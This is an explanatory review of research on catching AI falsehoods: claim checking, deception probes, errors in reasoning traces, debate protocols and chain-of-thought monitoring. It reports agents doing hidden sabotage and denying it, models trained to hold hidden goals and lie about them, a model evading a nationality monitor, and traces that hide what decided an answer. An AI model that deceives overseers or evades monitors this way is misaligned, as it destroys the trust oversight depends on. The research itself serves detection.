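Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, reviewed 121 works and found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. They also warn that when a system translates a sentence into logic and then proves it, a wrong translation can produce a valid proof of a different claim. They call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no proof because it can pass scrutiny that an ordinary prediction would not.

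A claim can be correctly proved from a true premise and still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the premise is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will rise for "either France or some other European countries", because an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. But a reader would conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the premise doesn't support.

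Like Yi's results, this suggests checking what readers would probably infer. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list those inferences, but they don't test the idea. They also warn against rejecting every claim that leads readers to infer something it doesn't logically imply. For example, someone who hears that interest rates may rise reasonably infers that they may not, although this doesn't strictly follow.

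One objection is that liars rarely word their claims so carefully. Chan and colleagues reply that this may be true of people, but an AI system trained to get past logical filters could learn to do it.

### Checking figures against official records

Formal checking works best when an official record contains both the facts and the rule for combining them. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that checks AI answers to numerical questions about US companies. To check an answer about Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year, the program finds the amounts spent on research and development ($34,550 million) and on selling and administration ($27,601 million) in the company's filing. It also takes the formula from the filing, adds the figures to get $62,151 million, and accepts the AI's answer only if it matches after rounding. If it can't find the figures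 or a documented formula, it gives no verdict.

The researchers tested VeriFin on 600 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 92 wrong answers, and VeriFin accepted none of them, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. (Kekatos and colleagues give the number of wrong answers as 600, but that is the number of questions.) The published figures imply that VeriFin rejected all of the roughly 1,375 wrong answers from six AI models. It also rejected 46 of Claude's correct answers, about 9%, sometimes because it had chosen the wrong period, for example by checking a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data.

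A joint check tests whether the figures, dates, units and formula all fit together. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers by financial agents. They found 145 cases of missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, but only two of faulty arithmetic or a wrong sign. One agent compared Walmart's figure for the 2025 financial year with Tesla's for 2024, a mismatch that repeating the calculation would not have revealed.

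Their own checker accepted only one wrong answer in 596 decisions on Hall and colleagues' questions. On more complex answers from financial agents, only 77% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 56% for an AI judge. The near-perfect results come from questions that the researchers built from calculations in company filings, and most answers people want from an AI have no such record to check them against. Each test answer also received a single verdict, so these tests don't measure whether the checkers can find a few false statements in a long, mostly true report.

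### Probes for knowing falsehood

A probe scores an answer using the model's activations and doesn't need a record of the facts. To train one, researchers run a model on honest and deceptive answers and record its activations at chosen words. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until deceptive examples tend to score high and honest ones low.

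In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations. Half contained a knowing falsehood, which the researchers define as a statement the model believes to be false. They mostly inferred the model's beliefs from the conversation itself. For example, if a tool reports that a program failed and the model then tells the user it worked, the model has clear evidence against its own statement.

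The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a second, hidden task. The records of those runs therefore mixed honest work with sabotage. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much more deceptive the probe rated the answer "No" than "Yes".

Asking the agent whether it did anything wrong may help when sabotage makes up only a small part of the record. If the agent knows that it did, "No" is a short and wholly false answer, however small that part is. The researchers didn't vary the amount of sabotage to test this.

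The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The differences were larger at a false alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model tested, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the target steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The target steps included everything the agent did after the sabotage began, even harmless work. The agents were following instructions, so the test doesn't show that the probes would catch an agent that decided on its own to deceive.

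In another test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one denial was true, so a monitor that read only their words couldn't tell the models apart. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, but across eight models trained to have hidden goals, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997.

The researchers also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to those customers, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The model hadn't learned to promote the company to users of the free service, and when it made the same denials to them, the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

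Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements. If an AI filed the employee's hotel bill and knowingly left out the refund, the bill would contain no false statement for such a probe to catch. A direct question about whether it had left anything out might produce a false denial, but they didn't test that. A probe would probably also fail to flag the dangerous advice about warfarin if the model believes it.

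### What else a probe may be tracking

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a probe is detecting lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of identical factual statements, one following an instruction to pretend to be honest and the other an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than from whether the statement was true.

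Across 2,000 such probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. This could help catch mixed deception, because the intention might also show in the true sentences around a lie. But they note that earlier probes of this kind often flagged innocent fiction and role-play. Their probes also averaged activations over nearly the whole answer, so if only the false sentence stood out, a long answer would dilute the signal.

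No single probe worked well on every kind of deception. The standard one had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten collections of examples, and the best all-round replacement reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. On lies that a model told under pressure about facts it knew, the standard probe scored only 0.374, worse than guessing.

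*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's training can cause it to score below 0.5, so such a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth. In a simple game, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't learn to distinguish the true number from the number the model is supposed to report, because in those conversations they are always the same.

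With rivals, the two are opposites. On a model that always lied to rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true number was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including rivals. The prompt also stated the secret number, which made the task much easier than finding a false sentence in a long answer.

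### Why deceptive intent is hard to label

To test a detector for deceptive intent, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough known examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

An AI can mislead people without planning to. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door, as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have no idea what its owner believes and have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Researchers could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similar experiments are possible with AI models, but they take careful work for each behaviour.

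One of their examples closely resembles deception by selection. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it was concealing its reasons from the monitor or had just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

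Role-play causes another difficulty, because a model told to act as a liar may be following instructions without trying to fool anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid having to prove intent by testing for knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues consider this approach valuable but insufficient alone, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

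### Whether the false share matters

None of these studies varies the share of false claims within one AI answer while keeping everything else the same. Natarajan and colleagues mention that other researchers used a "deception dilution" dataset in 2025 to expose weaknesses in probes, but don't report how detection changed with the amount of deception. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data, a reply with one knowing falsehood has the same label as a reply full of them.

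The closest available tests vary the severity of an error rather than the share of the answer that is false. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several measures based on a model's activations, and all of them detected severe factual errors better than mild ones. Similarly, *MedHallu* (2025) found that the false medical answers most likely to fool AI detectors were closer in meaning to the correct answer. Severity can vary within a single sentence, so neither result shows whether a false sentence is harder to catch when more true ones surround it.

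If a checker examines an answer claim by claim, catches 80% of false claims, and rejects the answer when it finds one, it should reject 80% of answers with one false claim and more than 99.9% of those with five. But this assumes that missing one false claim doesn't change its chance of missing another. A checker that overlooked the Home Depot sales figure in the earnings release could miss all three false statements about that figure, and would then be no more likely to reject that memo than a memo with a single error.

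## Can a reader or a model find one bad step in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Each step usually relies on earlier ones, so one false step can make the conclusion false even if every later step follows correctly from it. By contrast, an investment memo with one wrong sales figure can still be right about everything else.

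Suppose a company asks an AI whether it can afford to send three-quarters of its 48 employees to a conference. Tickets cost $150 each, orders of at least 40 tickets get a 10% discount, and the budget is $5,000. A correct trace might have four steps:

1. Three-quarters of 48 is 36, so the company needs 36 tickets.
2. The discount requires an order of at least 40, so the company pays full price.
3. The tickets cost 36 × $150 = $5,400.
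4. That is more than $5,000, so the company can't afford them.

Suppose the first step gives 32 tickets instead of 36. An order of 32 doesn't qualify for the discount either, 32 × $150 is $4,800, and the company can apparently afford the tickets. The other three steps each follow from what came before, but the conclusion is wrong.

A trace can also go wrong by leaving out the discount's 40-ticket minimum. The remaining steps are that 36 tickets cost $5,400, that the 10% group discount reduces this to $4,860, and that the company can afford them. The arithmetic is right and the conference does offer the discount, so a reader who doesn't know about the minimum has no reason to object.

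A high share of correct steps is therefore weak evidence that the whole trace is sound. If each step of a 20-step trace has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Some errors don't change the final answer, but the share of correct steps doesn't show which ones do.

Most of the flawed traces in the studies below contain errors that researchers planted or unintentional mistakes by a model. The studies still show how well a checker might find a false step that someone inserted to deceive.

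### Readers and edited traces

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 people on traces about 400 moral situations, each presented as a picture and a short text. An AI model wrote traces that judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers checked that these were free of errors, then left some unchanged and edited each of the others to contain one kind of error. An omission removed a premise or step that the conclusion needed, a contradiction made the trace conflict with itself, and an invented detail described something that wasn't in the picture or text.

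Each participant read one trace, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

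The 15.5% for clean traces is the false alarm rate. Omissions raised the share of readers who reported an error only 24 percentage points above that rate, while the other two kinds of error raised it by more than 50. A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but has to think of a missing premise unaided. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case accepting the trace was not clearly a mistake.

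Every flawed trace in this study was made by editing a sound one. The results therefore rank different kinds of mixing, but they can't show whether a wholly invented trace would have been easier to catch.

Readers who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as readers of clean traces. Readers who noticed an error rated them at 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing the error may have reduced their trust, but readers who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for errors.

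Confident wording, such as "definitely", reduced the share of traces in which readers reported an error from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%. These figures must include clean traces, because readers reported errors in about 58% of flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some detections.

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, and omissions were again the hardest to detect. Depending on the model, detection rates were 30–68% for omissions, 50–88% for invented details and 70–94% for contradictions. Even with five attempts at each trace, the AI checker never caught 58% of the omissions, though it found every contradiction all five times.

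Better instructions helped more. Detection rose from 31% of omissions with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from not knowing what to look for. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

Omissions were also the most common fault that GPT-5.2 identified in the six models' unedited traces. The true number of omissions is uncertain because AI checkers miss many of them and can count harmless gaps as errors.

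### Wrong proofs that look right

Moral judgements are a difficult test because people disagree about the right answer. Mathematicians can more often agree on whether one step of a proof follows from another. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level results, and seven AI models then graded the same proofs.

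The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the flawed proofs, which the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all the proofs, close to the experts' figure, because two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones.

Many of the flawed proofs were near misses, with a sensible structure but a few fatal gaps, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Two of the weaker AI graders gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The figures for flawed proofs combine near misses with hopeless attempts, so they don't show which were easier to catch.

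Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well six models grade AI-written solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger ones, but the two groups rejected correct proofs at similar rates.

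Graders' typical mistakes were to repeat the flawed reasoning and declare it valid, or to supply a missing argument themselves and give the proof credit for it. One of the researchers' remedies uses the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

No single prompt caught all 140 errors. The strictest caught 108, and 12 prompts together caught almost all of them. But some of these prompts also led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore designed a vote in which a proof passes only if the model accepts it in at least 8 of 12 gradings. On one collection, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%.

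Requiring a model to check every step of a proof can make it a worse grader. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step evaluation led models to reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked how the proof as a whole resolved an apparent problem in one step.

### Planted errors and marking schemes

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Experts and AI models graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements.

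Two experts' grades agreed at 0.76. The AI models' grades all agreed with the experts' at below 0.70, even when the models had a correct solution and a marking scheme that listed what each part of the proof was worth. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53, because it had to solve the problem as well as grade the attempt.

Most models did better with the aids, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts more closely without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that such smaller models often couldn't follow the correct solution and made things up instead. An original is therefore less useful to a checker that can't understand it. Comparing two proofs, unlike comparing two photographs, requires understanding both, especially when a correct proof may use a different method from the original.

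Even with both aids, Gemini 3 Pro graded about 1.4 points too high on average. Its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to defend every possible grade and then repeatedly judge how fair each defence was, giving more attention to the promising ones.

### Small changes compared with proofs written from scratch

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing mixed proofs with fabricated ones. Its proofs are written in Lean, so a computer can check them. An AI made one set of flawed proofs by making a single small change to each correct proof, such as swapping one assumption for a similar one. It wrote others from the statement of the theorem alone, either with common mistakes or at great length with elaborate reasoning.

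Each test showed a model a correct proof and a flawed one, then repeated the question with the order reversed. The model scored a point only if it chose the correct proof both times, so independent guesses would score 25%.

| Model | Small change to a correct proof | Common mistakes, written from scratch | Long proof, written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
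| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 46% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 18% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 12% | 2% |

Small changes were the hardest for GPT-5.2 and perhaps for Claude Opus 4.5. They were the easiest for the last two models, which developers trained specifically to judge answers. Each figure comes from only 50 pairs, so differences of 10 or even 15 points could be due to chance.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. A model given a slightly altered proof alongside the correct one only has to check where they differ, an advantage most checkers wouldn't have. And a proof written from scratch can still contain many valid steps, so it isn't entirely fabricated, as an invented receipt is. The results don't show that mixing consistently makes a flawed proof harder to catch.

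Being able to write proofs didn't make a model good at judging them, either. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, mostly chose whichever proof came first. It chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second.

All the models in these grading studies are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which would probably score higher.

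### Finding where the error began

A process reward model scores each step of a trace instead of giving one score to the whole. Developers use these scores to train other models or to choose the best of several answers. Because each step has its own score, many good steps can't average out a bad one. But to train such a model, developers need traces in which they know which step is wrong.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, make such traces much like the altered ticket example. They start with a correct chain of logic, change one step, and use a theorem prover to check that the new step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The prover then recalculates the later steps to match the error. Finally, a language model turns the chain into ordinary prose.

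In a test of several existing models on 100 of these traces, each with 7 to 10 steps, GPT-5 judged 86.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first bad step in only 57.5% of traces. On the same two measures, Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 63.2% and 10.3%.

Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step checking, but ordinary step checking alone would produce a gap this large. To identify a first error in the fifth step, a model has to accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. If each judgement is independent, a model that is right 86.6% of the time will get all five right 49% of the time. The same calculation gives 74% for Gemini 3.1 and 10% for Kimi K2.5, and all three models did at least as well as calculated.

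The first step a checker rejects may not be where the error began. Suppose the trace with 32 tickets had a fifth step, "The 12 employees who stay behind can answer the phones." A checker who has accepted the 32 will reject this step because 48 − 32 is 16. But 12 is correct, and the mistake is in the first step.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method meant to trace such errors back to their source. PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can follow from it. If the two results conflict, it breaks that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists a few steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. In the ticket example, changing 32 to 36 would explain the 12 employees who stay behind.

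On 400 school-level mathematics traces, PRO found the source of the error somewhat more often than a method that only works forwards. The gain was 5.8 percentage points with one underlying model, about 1 or 2 points with two others and zero with the fourth. PRO did better on medical traces, where a statement can seem plausible even when it follows an earlier error in the diagnosis. With Qwen2.5-32B, it located 40.0% of medical errors, compared with 27.6% for the forward method. But it accepted 71.1% of the sound traces, compared with 81.8%, so part of the gain may come from flagging traces more readily, whether or not they contain errors.

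Both methods did worse on longer traces, which give the checker more places to search. On an addition problem of adjustable size, the forward method's score fell from 99.4% at the smallest size to 46.6% at the largest, while PRO's fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

### Signs of error in a model's activations

A checker with access to the model can also look for evidence outside the text. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a mathematics trace would reach the wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B. A classifier that used the text's word frequencies had an AUROC of only 0.59.

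Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because the probe used activations from the end of the whole trace, while the text classifier used only the first step. When the probe was also limited to the first step, its AUROC was 0.79. The 0.95 was also unusually high. Four other models had whole-trace AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally but conceal them in the text. As support, they note that the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces, barely below the 4.87 for correct ones. But the classifier's low score doesn't show that a competent reader would miss the error. The classifier counts words and can't do arithmetic, so it would treat a step that says 32 tickets much like one that says 36. A person could multiply 48 by three-quarters and find the mistake at once.

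The probe might also have learned to recognise difficult problems rather than bad reasoning. To test this, the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts had higher error scores on average, clearly for three models but only slightly for a fourth. This suggests the probe detects something about the attempt itself.

A score for the whole trace can show that something is probably wrong, but not which step to examine. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 answers to each problem, choosing the answer with the lowest error score was also less accurate than choosing the most common one (62% versus 75%). The errors were honest mistakes, so the study didn't test whether the same signal would appear when a model inserts a false step on purpose.

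### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People sometimes know that an argument is wrong but can't find the bad step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither side of a debate could find with a feasible amount of computation.

The problem arises in a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems debate an answer, and a person judges who is right. To save the judge's time, the debaters divide the argument into smaller claims and choose one to dispute, then repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. This works if the honest debater can always find a false claim to dispute.

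In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a reader can't find the bad step. A dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He splits the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long, so the honest debater has to guess which range to dispute. The other debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and she has to guess again. She will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

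Under the usual rules, a debater who can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument can't win, so a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proposes a new kind of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability of each possible combination of true and false claims. For example, the estimator can say that exactly one of ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, even though the argument is certain to be unsound.

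The prover must now choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The next round of debate tests that answer, and the judge settles the last round. The prover gains only if it gets the direction of the error right, and the gain depends on the error's size. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover then splits that claim into ten more with another hidden flaw, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

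Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with any dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so a practical debate would have to divide an argument into only a few claims at a time.

### When small doubts add up

An estimator could also use low probabilities to defeat an honest argument. To prevent this, the protocol requires the argument to be stable, which means small doubts about individual claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

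Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies do. Serious flaws would have to overturn at least 100 of the 400 to remove the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being overturned, the expected number is at most four. The chance of losing 100 or more is therefore at most 4/100, or 4%, even if the same mistake affects many studies. The risk to the conclusion is at most four times the risk to each study, and they call this multiple ρ.

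In a proof with 20 necessary steps, ρ is 20, and a 1% risk of error in each step can add up to a 20% risk that the proof fails. Traces like the one about conference tickets also depend on every step, and the protocol is least useful for them. It takes much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims in each round.

If the prover can't find a stable way to present a true argument, the protocol rejects the argument. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one. A system that refused to answer most important questions would still be little help. The guarantees assume that the honest prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly, and they are mathematical results rather than tests on real AI systems.

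An early version of the prover-estimator paper had a slightly wrong definition of stability, which made its main theorem wrong too. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the mistake.

### When a computer checks every step

A formal proof checker checks every step. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the theorem's assumptions, earlier results and the rules of logic. It rejects a proof with one bad step in 10,000, just as it would reject one with a hundred. Mixing a few false parts with many valid ones doesn't hide them from a check that covers everything and can verify each part exactly.

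Lean also catches omissions within the proof, which human readers and AI models often miss. If the author leaves out a necessary step, part of the theorem remains unproved and Lean reports an error, whereas some AI graders fill in the missing argument themselves.

In a study by Ulusan and colleagues, the best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, consistently preferred the correct proof in only 59.8% of pairs. Lean rejected all the flawed Lean proofs, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had used Lean to decide which proofs were flawed.

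Lean gives no partial credit, which is one reason developers still want AI graders. A proof that fails only at its last step gets the same result as nonsense, so the result gives a model learning to write proofs no signal that it was close.

Formal checking also requires a formal proof, but most people and AI models explain their reasoning in ordinary language. Naik and colleagues say that automatic translation still handles the variety and ambiguity of ordinary-language proofs poorly. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a mistranslation can also produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. On many subjects, such as the moral situations in Park and colleagues' study, people may not even agree on the premises.

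Even in mathematics, a formal checker takes a theorem's assumptions as given. Lean could confirm all the arithmetic in the trace that applies the group discount to 36 tickets. If the person who wrote the formal version had left out the discount's 40-ticket minimum, Lean would also accept the conclusion that the company can afford the tickets.

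## What if the reasoning trace leaves out what decided the answer?

Suppose a manager asks an AI to choose between two hotels for a conference. The Grand is nearer the venue, and the Plaza is $20 a night cheaper. She mentions in passing that her brother manages the Grand. In its trace, the AI writes that the Grand saves everyone a half-hour walk, that this is worth more than $20, and that the company should book it. Every step is reasonable, but the AI would have picked the Plaza if she hadn't mentioned her brother.

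Checking the steps won't reveal this. Readers often miss a gap like the 40-ticket minimum left out of the ticket trace, but this argument has no gap, and the Grand may even be the better choice. The trace omits only why the AI preferred this argument to an equally good one for the Plaza. Like a misleading truth, it leads the reader to conclude wrongly that the walk decided the matter. A probe for knowing falsehood might find nothing, since the AI says nothing untrue about the hotels.

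The manager could ask again without the remark, but one repeat would prove little because a model's answers often vary. Suppose the AI picks the Grand in 80 of 100 runs with the remark and 50 of 100 without it. The remark probably changed about 30 of the 80 choices, but nobody can tell which 30 if all the traces are about the walk.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. It is monitorable if a given monitor can use it to detect misconduct, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace.

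A faithful reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch a problem, and a monitor can sometimes catch one from an unfaithful trace. A model might faithfully write out a subtle error that the monitor isn't skilled enough to notice. Or it might write that it will fake a test result because time is short, when time had nothing to do with its decision. The stated reason is false, but a monitor can still catch the faking.

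In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for real examples of both. In the first, models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers suppressed a pattern in one model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, which changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11, so the result is modest evidence that the reasoning in the trace affected the answer. Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Even when they were given the right answer, their majority verdict matched the human grade only 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The grading was hard for people too, since two human graders agreed only moderately.

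In the second example, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that cited an authority. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Whether the traces were faithful remains unknown.

A trace can be unfaithful in several ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe traces that justify an answer the model has already reached, traces that help the model compute something the words don't describe, and traces that hide a message in the choice of words. Hint experiments test for the first kind, but no single test detects all three.

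### The hint test

A hint experiment usually has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted one more often than chance would explain, the hint influenced the model.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint to 12 open-weight models, whose full traces can be read. Each model wrote a long thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched those responses for keywords related to the hint.

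| Where the keywords appeared | Responses | Share of the 10,506 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

The 55.4% and 11.8% are about 17% and 3.5% of all 35,000 responses. Among the responses that followed the hint, a monitor would find a mention of it in about a third if it read only the answers, and in 88% if it also read the thinking text.

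Some of the omissions are just brevity. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning reached A, the correct answer, and mentioned that the answer key in the hint listed C, but its reply to the user was only the letter C. Others are more misleading. On a question about diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported B, but its answer defended the hinted option, D, with an argument that was absent from the thinking text. The argument was that diabetes increases urine output, which is often true, and that this prevents mineral build-up on the catheter.

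The percentages are less certain than they look. Young counts a response as influenced if it matches the hint instead of the correct answer, even if the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without a hint and spreads its errors evenly. It would choose the hinted option 10% of the time by chance, which is a third of the rate in the study. The keyword search misses paraphrases, but its keywords also include ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can easily appear for unrelated reasons in a thinking text thousands of words long.

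The share of hint-following responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The results also varied by type of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both the thinking text and the answer, and only 2.4% mentioned it in neither.

### Casual remarks and direct instructions

In many tests of monitors, researchers tell a model to do something and hide it. The remark about the manager's brother is different, because nobody asked the AI to act on it or conceal it. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared the two situations by giving seven models the same irrelevant details in two forms. The implicit form was usually a casual remark, and the explicit form was an instruction to act on the detail and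 conceal having done so.

A monitor based on GPT-5 then read each trace, with instructions on which detail to look for. The detection rates below cover only cases in which the detail shifted the model's behaviour. For ratings, that means details that significantly changed the average score, such as a patient's comment that Mercury was in retrograde.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with guidance against bias |
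|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% (six models) | Not tested |
| Choice of software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

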